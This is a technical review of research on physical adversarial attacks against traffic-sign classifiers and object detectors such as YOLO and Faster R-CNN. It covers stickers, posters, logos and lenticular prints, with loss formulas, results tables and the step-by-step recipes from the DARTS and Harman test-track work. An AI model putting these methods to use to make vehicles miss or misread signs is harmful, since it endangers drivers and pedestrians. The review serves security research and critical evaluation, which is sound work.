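In July 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois argued that a car approaching a stop sign altered with a printed pattern would misread the sign in a few camera frames and read it correctly in the rest, because a pattern computed for one view works only from a narrow range of distances. Two other teams replied within weeks. By December the Illinois researchers were publishing their own attacks.

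### The July experiments

The Illinois group was answering *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Kurakin's team had printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, and a classifier still misread many of them. But they held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, and software then cropped each picture and warped it back to its original size and shape, so the classifier never received a small or slanted picture.

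The Illinois group also varied the camera's distance from the sign. They altered images of stop signs with three attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and an iterative one that takes many small steps. They designed some of the patterns to fool a classifier and others to fool the YOLO detector. They printed the images on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so if the sign filled the width of the page, these distances correspond to only about 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a full-size sign.

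They scored the results with the destruction rate, a measure that Kurakin and colleagues had introduced:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv})}\;C(T(X^k_{adv}))}{\sum_{k} C(X^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv})}}.$$

$X^k$ is a clean image, $X^k_{adv}$ is its altered version, and $T$ stands for printing and photographing. $C$ is 1 if the network labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the bar swaps the two values. The denominator is the number of altered images that fool the network on the computer, and the numerator is the number of those that the network labels correctly after printing and photographing. If 50 altered images fool the network on the computer and 16 of them no longer fool it in the photographs, the destruction rate is 32%.

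The iterative attack's destruction rate, the share of patterns that did not survive, was 32% at 0.5 m and 86% at 1.5 m.

The group also ran a road test. They cut out larger prints, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign, and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered prints. It labelled one "sports ball" in two frames, which the group put down to low resolution and ordinary error. In the lab, one altered sign was labelled "toilet" from about 20 cm away, but only at one angle.

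The baseline in these experiments was weak: YOLO found the stop sign in only 30% of the photographs of clean full-scene prints. In one set of pictures, it found every sign, altered or not, at 0.5 m and none at 1.5 m. The destruction rate doesn't correct for this because it checks the clean digital image, not a photograph of it. A sign that YOLO misses because it is small therefore counts as an attack that survived. This error makes the attack look more successful, so it can't explain the rise to 86%, but it makes the two distances hard to compare.

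A bigger problem is that the group computed each pattern for a single fixed image, without allowing for changes in distance or angle. Their attack on YOLO also tried to change everything the detector outputs, including the position of the boxes, and they acknowledged that this wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. They showed that existing attacks were fragile, but not that a better attack would be.

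Some patterns computed against the classifier even worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, probably because they were coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up from farther away. The group mentioned this only in passing, but it was a sign that an attacker could design for distance. They also asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and thought that if not, the whole subject might be just a curiosity.

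### The replies from OpenAI and the RP2 team

OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, about a week later. In it, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary patterns are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by just 0.2% changed a classifier's label from "desktop computer" back to "tabby cat". But a pattern computed over many random sizes kept working at all of them.

The first version of the paper on expectation over transformation (EOT), which followed that month, showed why the averaging was necessary. Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as "oil filter" at any zoom between 1 and 5 times, the same change in apparent size as when a car approaches a sign from 50 m away to 10 m. A pattern computed for one size worked only at that size, and one computed for five fixed sizes worked at those five but failed in between. Only the EOT pattern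 worked reliably over the whole range, and a printed version also fooled the classifier through a phone camera from various distances and angles.

That was a good answer to the July question as far as classifiers go. It didn't involve a detector or a road sign.

The RP2 team's reply, which involved road signs, appeared in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the RP2 paper. The team accepted that the three older methods had failed when printed on paper, but said this was because those methods aim for changes too small for people to notice, which get lost in printing and photography. They described the Illinois patterns as imperceptible, which seems unfair because the Illinois group had deliberately used much larger changes than usual and reported that smaller ones did even worse.

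Evtimov and colleagues also pointed out that the earlier printed attacks, such as the cat, altered the entire picture, including its background, and had been tested only indoors under controlled conditions. Their own evidence was the drive-by test on LISA-CNN, and they left detectors to later work.

### The October rejoinder

For *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, the Illinois group ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos. The detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, YOLO found the signs with posters and stickers about as well as it found real ones. Faster R-CNN did better than YOLO, especially on small, distant signs. YOLO's results improved when the RP2 team supplied full-resolution copies of the videos.

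The group gave no detection rates and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance testing. Their videos make it hard to believe that the RP2 signs fooled these detectors. But the RP2 team had computed its patterns for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the experiment tested whether the patterns transferred to other models as well as whether they worked on detectors. The signs might also have failed on an unrelated classifier, but nobody tested this. COCO also has no speed limit signs, so neither detector could have given the label that the stickers were designed to produce.

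The group offered four reasons why a classifier fed with cropped signs is a poor model of a detector.

The critics' main objection was to the cropping. Cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, a stop sign looks half as wide as it does head-on but just as tall. Resizing the crop to a square stretches the sign back into a regular octagon, so the classifier loses little except some horizontal detail. In the critics' view, the RP2 team had moved the camera but had never really tested the stickers against changes of distance and angle.

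This was partly a guess, because the RP2 team had not yet explained how they cropped their images. It was a good guess, since they had cropped every image by hand. But the looser crops they tried later mainly weakened the targeted attack. Careful cropping therefore explains some of that attack's success and hardly any of the classifier's failure to label the sign "stop".

A related argument concerns box placement. Searching a larger set of boxes for a perfect fit would produce more false alarms, so detectors accept boxes that fit loosely, and the pattern reaches the labelling step at many different offsets. Under Faster R-CNN's training threshold of 0.7 IoU, for example, a box of the right size can be 17 pixels to one side of a sign 100 pixels wide and still pass.

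They also thought the classifiers' inputs were too small. A 32 by 32 image gives an attacker only 1,024 pixels to work with, nearly all of them on the sign. The original YOLO divides a 448-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many. This argument is convincing for a nearby sign, but a distant sign 20 pixels wide covers only about 400 of those pixels, so the detector gets no more pixels of the sign than the classifier does.

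Finally, a detector such as YOLO uses pixels outside a box to decide what is inside it, and a tight crop removes those pixels. The group admitted that they didn't know how much this information mattered. Zhao and colleagues' 2019 tests suggested that it mattered a lot, because their hiding attack worked much less often outdoors when the sign was on a pole.

The group also made a more theoretical argument. If a pattern keeps working as the camera's distance and two viewing angles change, then the network's errors must form a continuous three-dimensional sheet in the space of possible images. It would be odd for errors to be arranged so neatly, and the group preferred the simpler explanation that tight cropping had removed most of the variation. That might account for the RP2 results, but not for OpenAI's cat, which fooled a classifier over a range of sizes with no cropping to restore the original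 size. The group knew about the cat and objected mainly that the version that still worked when rotated had obviously been tampered with.

They concluded that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical pattern that fools a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. They also gave what they called quite good reasons why such patterns might not exist, and thought it more likely that a pattern would work only occasionally, from the right viewpoint.

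### December

Two months later three of the four had built one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and marked the eight corners of the sign by hand in every frame. Software could then paste a pattern $\mathcal{T}$ onto the sign in each frame $i$ with the right size, slant and brightness. They looked for the pattern that minimises

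$$\Phi(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{b\in B_i(\mathcal{T})}\phi(b),$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $B_i(\mathcal{T})$ is the set of stop-sign boxes that Faster R-CNN finds in frame $i$, and $\phi(b)$ is the stop-sign score of box $b$. In other words, they pushed down the highest-scoring box in each frame, averaged over all the frames. This is the same idea as EOT, with video frames in place of simulated views.

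In digital tests, Faster R-CNN detected the clean sign in every frame but the altered signs in only 12 of 260 frames. The patterns also partly worked against YOLO, which they were not designed for. By the paper's counts, YOLO still detected 45% of the altered signs in front of trees and 88% of those against the sky.

Paper was harder. The team printed three patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. They made one pattern with no limit on the size of the change and another with a penalty for straying from a normal stop sign. For the third they kept the penalty but ran the optimisation for far longer, which gave an extreme design. Adding up their counts by background gives these detection rates for Faster R-CNN:

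| Printed pattern | Altered, trees behind | Clean, trees behind | Altered, sky behind | Clean, sky behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No size penalty | 72% | 99% | 60% | 27% |
| Size penalty | 33% | 92% | 49% | 35% |
| Size penalty, extreme | 17% | 92% | 49% | 63% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that only the extreme pattern worked as a physical object, but the counts do not fully support this. The ordinary pattern with a size penalty also hid the sign fairly well in front of trees, and even the extreme pattern had only a modest effect against the sky, where Faster R-CNN detected it in 48 of 51 frames at close range. The clean sign was also smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, which made it harder to detect and probably explains why two of the altered signs were detected more often than it was against the sky. A clean sign of the same size would have been a much better control.

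All three patterns changed the sign drastically. Patterns confined to a small area, like stickers, mostly failed even on the computer. They sometimes hid a distant sign there, but not one at medium or close range. The team took this as evidence that the box-finding step gives detectors some natural protection.

The RP2 team had more success with stickers that month. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed on video that two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign kept YOLO v2 from detecting it until the camera was close. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames of the same video, although the team had computed them for YOLO. The note is only a few pages long, gives no success rates and only outlines the algorithm.

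Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticized both papers in *ShapeShifter*. They said the Illinois pattern was very large and blended into the background so well that even people would struggle to see the sign. They also said the RP2 note kept its method secret and showed only an indoor video filmed at short distance. They were presenting a rival attack, but both complaints are fair, and the first is consistent with the difference between trees and sky in the table.

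### Which claims held up

The Illinois group was right that the patterns available in mid-2017 did not fool detectors. The RP2 team didn't dispute this, and its December note starts from the premise that detectors are harder to fool with the same patterns.

The suggestion that robust patterns might not exist at all was wrong. The Illinois group's own December 2017 patterns already refuted it, at least with trees in the background. By July 2018, Eykholt and colleagues had full results in which YOLO v2 missed the sign in about 85% of indoor frames with either a poster or stickers, and Chen and colleagues had fooled Faster R-CNN from a moving car.

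Their point about classifiers has held up best. To attack a detector, the RP2 team had to simulate a wider range of conditions than before and make the pattern work wherever the sign appeared in the frame. Chen and colleagues add that Faster R-CNN may cover one sign with several proposals of different sizes and shapes, and the attacker has to fool all of them. A high success rate on cropped signs is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a system that has to locate the signs itself.

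The December road tests contradicted the July argument about voting, which depended on attacks weakening with distance so that a car would collect plenty of correct readings early in its approach. With trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs in 17% of the far frames and 55% of the near ones, compared with 88% and 100% for clean signs. A car that votes over frames would start with mostly wrong readings, and the correct ones might come too late for it to brake.

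## Hiding and inventing signs for full detectors

LISA-CNN outputs 17 numbers for each image, one for each kind of sign, and an attacker only has to make a wrong one the largest. YOLO v2 outputs 153,425 numbers for each frame: a confidence, four coordinates and 80 class probabilities for each of the five boxes in each of its 19 × 19 grid cells. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must keep the stop-sign score of all 1,805 boxes below the threshold, wherever the sign is in the frame and however large it looks.

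When Eykholt and colleagues began adapting RP2 to detectors, their patterns failed as soon as they moved the sign from its original place in the image. They thought this was probably because a detector also uses the sign's surroundings, so they gave the sign a new random position and rotation in each round of the optimisation.

### Pushing down the highest score

Their hiding attack minimises

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s,\,b}\;P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

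Here $x$ is the scene with the altered sign, $f_\theta(x)$ is the detector's full output, and $P$ picks out the probability of the label $y$ ("stop sign") in box $b$ of cell $s$. The loss is the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the frame.

A toy example shows why the attacker uses the highest value instead of the average. Suppose three boxes overlap the sign, and the detector discards any box that scores below 0.25:

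| Pattern | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Pattern A has the lower average score, but the detector still finds the sign through box 1. Pattern B has the lower maximum and hides the sign completely. A drawback of minimizing the maximum is that only one box affects the loss at a time, so the software lowers that box's score until another box has the highest score, then works on that one.

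The rest of the formula is the same as in RP2, except that total variation replaces the old size penalty.

### Raising a box from nothing

An appearing attack needs only one box to pass the threshold, but on a blank wall the confidence and the class probability of every box are close to zero. Eykholt and colleagues raise them one after the other:

$$\text{raise}\quad\begin{cases}P_{\text{box}}(s,b) & \text{while } P_{\text{box}}(s,b)\le 0.2,\\[2pt] P(s,b,y) & \text{once } P_{\text{box}}(s,b)>0.2.\end{cases}$$

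$P_{\text{box}}$ is the box confidence. Suppose a box on the wall starts with a confidence of 0.03 and a stop-sign probability of 0.01, which multiply to a score of 0.0003. Raising the stop-sign probability alone to 0.5 would only bring the score to 0.015. If the sticker first raises the confidence to 0.21, the same stop-sign probability gives a score of 0.105, just above the team's threshold of 0.1.

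At YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, a box with a confidence of 0.21 could not pass, even if its stop-sign probability were 1.

### What the detectors missed in 2018

For the hiding attack, the team filmed several seconds of video of a full poster and of a real stop sign with two rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet (9 m) away. They ran YOLO v2 on the videos, then ran Faster R-CNN on them to see whether the patterns transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign:

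| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The stickers did almost as well as the poster against YOLO v2, although they covered much less of the sign. They were less effective once they began to leave the camera's view, when YOLO v2 detected the sign in many of the frames. This didn't happen with the poster, probably because some part of its pattern was always visible.

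The transfer results are weaker than they look. The version of Faster R-CNN the team used reports only objects recognised with at least 80% confidence, so a stop sign recognised with 75% confidence would have counted as hidden. Even with this advantage, the stickers failed in four out of five outdoor frames. The team didn't report how often Faster R-CNN missed an unaltered sign at that threshold.

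For the appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of a printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet (3 m). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Using several copies gave the attack more than one chance in each frame, and a car's detector would have to detect a false sign from much farther away. They call these results preliminary. They had spent less time on this attack and simulated fewer conditions, and its success depended heavily on the patch's size, the patch's surroundings and the camera's movement.

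They also noticed that in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles, the camera recorded only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering, not the fine pattern. They suggested that an attacker could overcome this by attaching pieces to the sign's edge to change its outline.

### ShapeShifter and the many proposals

In April 2018, Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly. To fool every proposal on the sign at once, their method, ShapeShifter, averages the loss over all the proposals and combines this with expectation over transformation:

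$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_i\big(M_t(x,x'),\,y^{*}\big)\right]+c\,\|x'-x_o\|_2^2.$$

$x'$ is the altered sign and $x_o$ the ordinary one. $M_t$ scales, rotates and moves the altered sign by a random transformation $t$ and places it on a background photograph $x$. $L_i$ is the loss on proposal $i$ of $m$, and it is small when that proposal gets the attacker's label $y^{*}$. The weight $c$ limits how far the sign may depart from a normal one. (The published formula also passes $x'$ through a function that keeps every pixel within the valid range.)

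Because the loss is logarithmic, averaging it over the proposals mostly avoids the weakness in the three-box example, where one proposal could survive the attack. If three proposals give the target label a probability of 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.01, their losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.6. The average is about 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from the fourth proposal, so the optimisation can reduce the average most by raising that proposal's probability.

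Faster R-CNN also deletes overlapping proposals before the second stage. Each proposal is either kept or deleted, so this step has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues work around this by running the first stage normally, treating the surviving proposals as fixed, and computing the gradient only for their labels. After each small change to the sign, they run the first stage again to get new proposals. This approximation was good enough to find patterns that worked.

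They changed only the red part of the sign, because people notice colour changes more on light surfaces and because leaving the white letters intact allowed a much stronger pattern while the sign still read STOP. They made one sign to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball and one as anything but a stop sign, each in a strong and a faint version.

Indoors, the team photographed the signs from the same 15 positions as in the RP2 tests and ignored any detection below 30% confidence. Faster R-CNN gave the strong "person" sign its intended label from 13 positions, but the strong "sports ball" sign from only six, mostly because it labelled that sign "cake" at close range. Each of these signs avoided the label "stop sign" from 14 positions, and the strong untargeted sign avoided it from 11. The faint versions did much worse, with two successes for "person" and four for "sports ball". All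 three strong signs failed at 60 degrees, an angle the team hadn't simulated.

They then drove towards the strong signs at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h) in a car park, starting about 200 feet (61 m) away and filming in 4K:

| Pattern | Frames | A wrong label | Nothing detected | "Stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 214 (53%) | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 (36%) | 284 (64%) | 0 |
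| Untargeted | 367 | 6 (2%) | 361 (98%) | 0 |

A real stop sign stood next to the altered one, and Faster R-CNN detected the real one in every frame. This is a better control than a separate drive past a clean sign because both signs had the same light, distance and camera movement. Distance therefore can't explain why the detector missed the altered sign.

In most frames, though, the detector missed the targeted signs instead of giving them the label Chen and colleagues wanted. This was hard to predict from the indoor photographs. Faster R-CNN had labelled the untargeted sign "clock" with 99% confidence from all seven positions between 10 and 20 feet, but it didn't report a clock in any frame of the drive.

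ShapeShifter also transferred badly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign through seven of them. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign transferred better, with three of the seven detectors finding a stop sign in four or fewer of its photographs. Chen and colleagues doubt that a safety-critical system would use an off-the-shelf detector whose classes include sports balls.

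The strong patterns were also easy to see. In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to make theirs look like damage from rain and sunlight by limiting the area and strength of the changes. Their patterns fooled Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2 up to 73% of the time indoors and 82% outdoors. The team also printed and photographed the ShapeShifter signs and the Illinois group's signs, and their own did better or nearly as well. By their measure, their smallest change was less than a third the size of the largest in the earlier work.

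### Hidden layers and realistic streets

Zhao and colleagues wanted a hiding attack that worked from up to 25 m away. They attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN using the usual method with two additions.

One was a term that disturbs the detector's hidden layers, the stages between the image and the final output. A sign's features pass through these layers on the way, so Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a pattern which disrupts them early should be harder to undo later. Their software runs the same scene through the detector twice, with a clean sign and with the altered one. It cuts out the part of each hidden layer's output that corresponds to the sign and averages each type of feature over that area. The sum of the squared differences between the two sets of averages is $D$, and the attack minimises

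$$\alpha\,C+\beta\,p+\frac{c}{D},$$

where $C$ is the box confidence, $p$ is the stop-sign probability, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are 1, 1 and 0.1. If a change to the stickers raises $D$ from 0.5 to 2, the last term falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The loss therefore rewards the change even if the final output is still the same.

The other addition was a more realistic set of training scenes. Because a stop sign is harder to hide in its usual surroundings, a pattern can do well on random backgrounds before it is good enough for a street. Zhao and colleagues collected suitable backgrounds with an image search:

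- A search for "stop sign" gives photographs that already contain one. The software finds the sign, estimates its angle from the shape of its box, and puts the altered sign in its place at the same size and angle. A box half as wide as it is tall means that the camera was about 60 degrees to the side.
- A search for "road" gives street scenes without a sign. The software finds the road in the picture and places the altered sign, with its pole, next to it.

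The backgrounds made a bigger difference than the hidden-layer term. In head-on videos between 5 and 25 m, they raised the success rate from 31% to 53% against YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN. Adding the hidden-layer term raised the YOLO v3 rate from 53% to 60%, a gain small enough that differences between videos could explain part of it.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the hidden layers and found that the new patterns disturbed more of them. But the software was optimising for that disturbance, so the result shows only that the optimisation worked, not that the disturbance made the stickers more robust.

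They limited colour saturation, rather than penalising unprintable colours as RP2 does, because their printer reproduced dull colours more accurately than vivid ones.

Zhao and colleagues chose the size of their stickers by testing different sizes on 10,000 simulated views each. The success rate reached 90% when the stickers covered about 20% of the sign and levelled off at around 97% when they covered 25%, so they kept the coverage between 20% and 25%. The printed stickers did much worse outdoors. A red version, meant to blend in with the sign, worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames against either detector. They think its colour was too close to the sign's.

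### One poster for near and far

YOLO v3 detects objects at three scales, using a coarse, a medium and a fine grid, and reports an object if it is detected at any of them. An appearing attack therefore needs to cause a false detection at only one scale. Zhao and colleagues chose the fine 52 × 52 grid, which detects small objects. It relies on fewer pixels, and they found it easier to attack.

A poster looks larger as the car approaches, so the attack nests one pattern inside another. The whole poster is small enough for the fine grid when seen from far away, but only its centre is when seen from nearby. For example, if the central pattern is a quarter of the poster's width, it looks as large from 5 m as the whole poster does from 20 m. During the optimisation, the software changes the whole poster when the poster appears small in the simulated view, and only the centre when the poster appears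 large.

The loss for this attack applies to the grid cell where the poster is, and the software works out that cell again for every frame:

$$1-C+\beta\sum_j (p_j-y_j)^2.$$

$C$ is again the box confidence, $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the class the attacker wants and 0 for the others. Unlike the 2018 attack, this one raises the confidence and the class probability together.

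On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 m at every angle tested, and in over 80% of head-on frames up to 25 m. In the driving tests, the poster worked in 63% to 81% of frames, slightly more than the hiding stickers.

How well the patterns transferred depended on the detector used to compute them. Hiding stickers computed on Faster R-CNN also worked against other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those computed on YOLO v3 mostly worked in less than 20%. YOLO v3's appearing poster transferred better than the stickers computed on it, fooling three other detectors in about half of the outdoor frames. One of these, Mask R-CNN, reported a stop sign on the poster in 56% of frames but missed the stickered sign in only about 9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training had made Mask R-CNN very sensitive to stop signs, so it rarely missed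 a real one and easily accepted a false one.

### Why hiding fails up close and inventing fails far away

Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack worked best at long range, and their appearing attack worked best at short range. They attribute the first result to the detector recognising the sign better as it gets closer. A distant stop sign scores only slightly above the detection threshold, while a nearby one scores well above it.

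Suppose a clean sign scores 0.9 at 8 m and 0.4 at 22 m, and stickers cut both scores by 60%. The near sign falls to 0.36 and the far one to 0.16. With a detection threshold of 0.25, the stickers hide only the far sign.

A false sign has no real sign underneath, so the detector's score for it depends entirely on how much of the printed pattern the camera records. Distance blurs the pattern, a wide viewing angle squeezes it, and sunlight reflecting off the paper can wash it out.

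The detector's ordinary misses explain only a small part of the stickers' higher success rate at long range, according to a rough check using Zhao and colleagues' clean-sign tests. Averaged over the four angles, YOLO v3 missed a clean sign about 15% of the time at 20–25 m and less than 1% of the time at 10–15 m. The stickers' success rates at those distances were 89% and 70%. If every frame with a missed clean sign would also have been a miss with stickers, the stickers hid about 87% of the remaining signs at 20–25 m and 70% at 10–15 m.

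The same check can be applied to viewing angle. The stickers hid the sign in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% head-on, and the correction lowers these figures only slightly, to about 81% and 59%.

The Illinois group's December 2017 posters also became easier to detect as the car approached, at least with trees behind them. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 reproductions, Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid the sign in every frame at 25–30 m but in only 57% of frames at 5–10 m. The pattern did not hold for a 2022 hiding attack, which in the same tests hid the sign in only 3% of frames at 15–20 m but in many more at shorter and longer distances.

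### Speed limit signs, and one unnamed car

That 2022 attack comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Jia, Lu and colleagues. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the early attacks on detectors all targeted the stop-sign class of general-purpose networks. Jia and colleagues attacked a YOLO v5 detector trained on Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, a Chinese street-scene dataset with 221 sign classes. This let them test whether a pattern could make the detector misclassify one traffic sign as another, which Eykholt and colleagues had left for later work. Their main example was a 40 km/h speed limit sign.

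They designed four attacks, each with its own loss: a hiding attack, an appearing attack, and untargeted and targeted misreading attacks, which they call "non-target" and "target". Unlike a hiding pattern, a misreading pattern must change only the label while the detector still draws a box with high confidence.

YOLO v5 outputs more boxes than YOLO v2. It uses grids of 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 cells with three boxes per cell, or 25,200 boxes in all. Most of them are unrelated to the sign, so Jia and colleagues make the optimisation more efficient by filtering the output before computing the loss, keeping either a single box or a group of boxes.

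They also tried to simulate the effects of a car's camera, adding reduced resolution and blur from camera shake to the usual changes of size and angle. They tested the printed signs at up to 30 m and up to 60 degrees to either side, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. Wang and colleagues give the paper's success rate for the hiding attack as 98.8%. Their own reproduction reached 98.7% at the same distances, but averaged only 47.5% over the whole range from 0 to 30 m.

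The patterns also reportedly transferred well. Wang and colleagues list an average transfer rate of 89.8%, taken from the original paper, compared with 46.1% for Zhao and colleagues' attack and 18.9% for the 2018 stickers. The three papers used different target detectors and test conditions, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

The paper stood out for its test on a real car, a new 2021 model that Jia and colleagues didn't name. They reported that the hiding and non-target attacks both fooled its sign recognition. The car recognises only speed limit signs and displays the limit after passing them. The University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* reproduces the paper's figure, which has one panel for the original 40 km/h sign and one for each attack.

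In one respect this is better evidence than any of the frame counts, because the dashboard display is the final output of the whole system, after any tracking or voting. Jia and colleagues had also computed the patterns without access to the car's network. But they don't give the number of trials, and Wang and colleagues say that earlier tests on commercial cars tried each attack only once. One success shows that the attack can work on that car, but gives almost no idea how often. Because the car is unnamed, nobody else can repeat the test on the same model. Wang and colleagues' own reproduction of the hiding attack failed on all four newer cars they tried.

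## Logos, adverts, lenticular prints, reflective materials and light

Anyone who looks closely at a sign with stickers on it can see that something is wrong, and a road worker can peel the stickers off. Some researchers have therefore looked for attacks that leave no suspicious pattern on a real sign. They disguise the pattern as a logo or an advert, or use materials and light that change a sign's appearance only at certain times, from certain angles or to certain cameras.

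### Logos and blank signs

A classifier trained only on traffic signs gives even a company logo a traffic sign label. This normally does little harm. *DARTS* (2018) found that its classifier labelled ordinary logos with low confidence and that the label changed with the viewing angle, so a system could discard the readings. *DARTS* then altered the logos until the classifier consistently gave them a chosen sign label with high confidence.

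Their method has five steps:

1. Take a high-resolution picture of a logo, an advert or a plain coloured disc, and make a mask of the area to change.
2. Shrink the picture and the mask to the classifier's input size, 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Compute a change that produces the chosen label across many simulated views.
4. Enlarge the change to the size of the original picture and add it.
5. Print the result and drive past it.

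In step 3, the software minimises

$$\frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)+\max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\,L\big),\qquad F(x)=\max\Big(\max_{j\ne T}\phi_j(x)-\phi_T(x),\,-K\Big).$$

$M$ is the mask, $\tau_i$ is one of $B$ simulated views, $c$ is a weight, and $\phi_j$ is the network's raw score for label $j$. $F$ measures how far the chosen label $T$ scores below the highest-scoring other label. If $T$ scores 9 and the best other label scores 12, $F$ is 3. Once $T$ leads by $K$, a bigger lead does not reduce $F$ further, so the optimisation can focus on the views that still fail. The last term stops decreasing once the size of the change falls below $L$, because very faint changes would be lost in printing.

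For blank signs, the team dropped the limit on the size of the change and restricted only its shape. The software filled a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!" with whatever colours produced the label.

In digital white-box tests, the classifier gave the intended label to 85.7% of 140 altered logos and to 65.1% of simulated views of them. For altered pictures of real signs, the rates were 54.3% and 36.7%, perhaps because an attack that starts from a logo does not have to override a genuine sign.

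For the road test, the team picked two designs of each kind that had done well in simulation and printed them as 30-inch (76 cm) posters. They drove towards each from 25 m at 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen, and processed every fifth frame. The same videos then served for a black-box test on a second classifier:

| Starting picture | Digital, black-box | Drive-by, white-box | Drive-by, black-box |
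|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 7.1% | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Logo | 14.3% | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Blank sign | 3.3% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The black-box attack looks far stronger on the road than on the computer because the digital column covers all the designs, while the last column covers only the best poster of each kind. Most designs didn't transfer, but an attacker who can test many needs only one that does. Both classifiers were also trained on the same German dataset, which makes transfer easier.

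The drive-by rates count only frames in which the detector found a sign. This detector looked only for circles, so a square advert would never have reached the classifier. A modern detector learns from street scenes full of logos and shop fronts, so it should be harder to fool this way.

More recently, Ma and colleagues applied the idea to full detectors, using an image generator to make the posters. They also tested in a simulator whether a false sign would affect driving. Their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while posters from earlier attacks never did, because the detector recognised them only at short range, too late for the car to react.

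### From a television screen to a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman adapted the method to attack a real car. They drew new random views at every step of the computation instead of reusing a fixed set, and they restricted the pattern to shades of grey. Grey blotches can pass for wear or sun damage, whereas colour stands out on a black and white speed limit number.

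The researchers couldn't inspect the car's network, and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool it. Printing hundreds of signs to find the few that worked would have been expensive, so they showed about 1,500 designs on a television. They photographed each one from 7 to 15 m away and up to 45° to the side. A classifier that wasn't used to make the designs then classified the photographs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it classified the clean sign correctly. The researchers chose the final set by hand, partly based on how visible the changes were.

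They put the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight. The car's internal data network showed how it had read each sign. Morgulis and colleagues saw four reactions:

- The car reported the correct speed limit.
- It reported the limit that the attackers had chosen.
- It reported nothing.
- Its sign recognition froze for about a minute.

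The researchers counted both the wrong speed limit and the freeze as successes, though they couldn't explain the freeze. Around 40% of the printed signs succeeded, and did so in almost every lap. This result is conservative because they counted no reading as a failed attack, even though a driver who gets no reading has also lost the use of sign recognition.

The 40% is a share of the designs that survived the screening, so it doesn't mean four in ten computed signs would fool a car. The consistency between laps is more impressive, especially at these speeds. But the test used one unnamed car from 2019 or earlier, and the printed patterns covered the whole face of the sign.

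### Two pictures in one sign

The *DARTS* team also tried to show the driver one sign and the camera another. They used lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when you tilt them:

1. Cut two pictures of the same size into thin strips, and print the strips alternately on one sheet.
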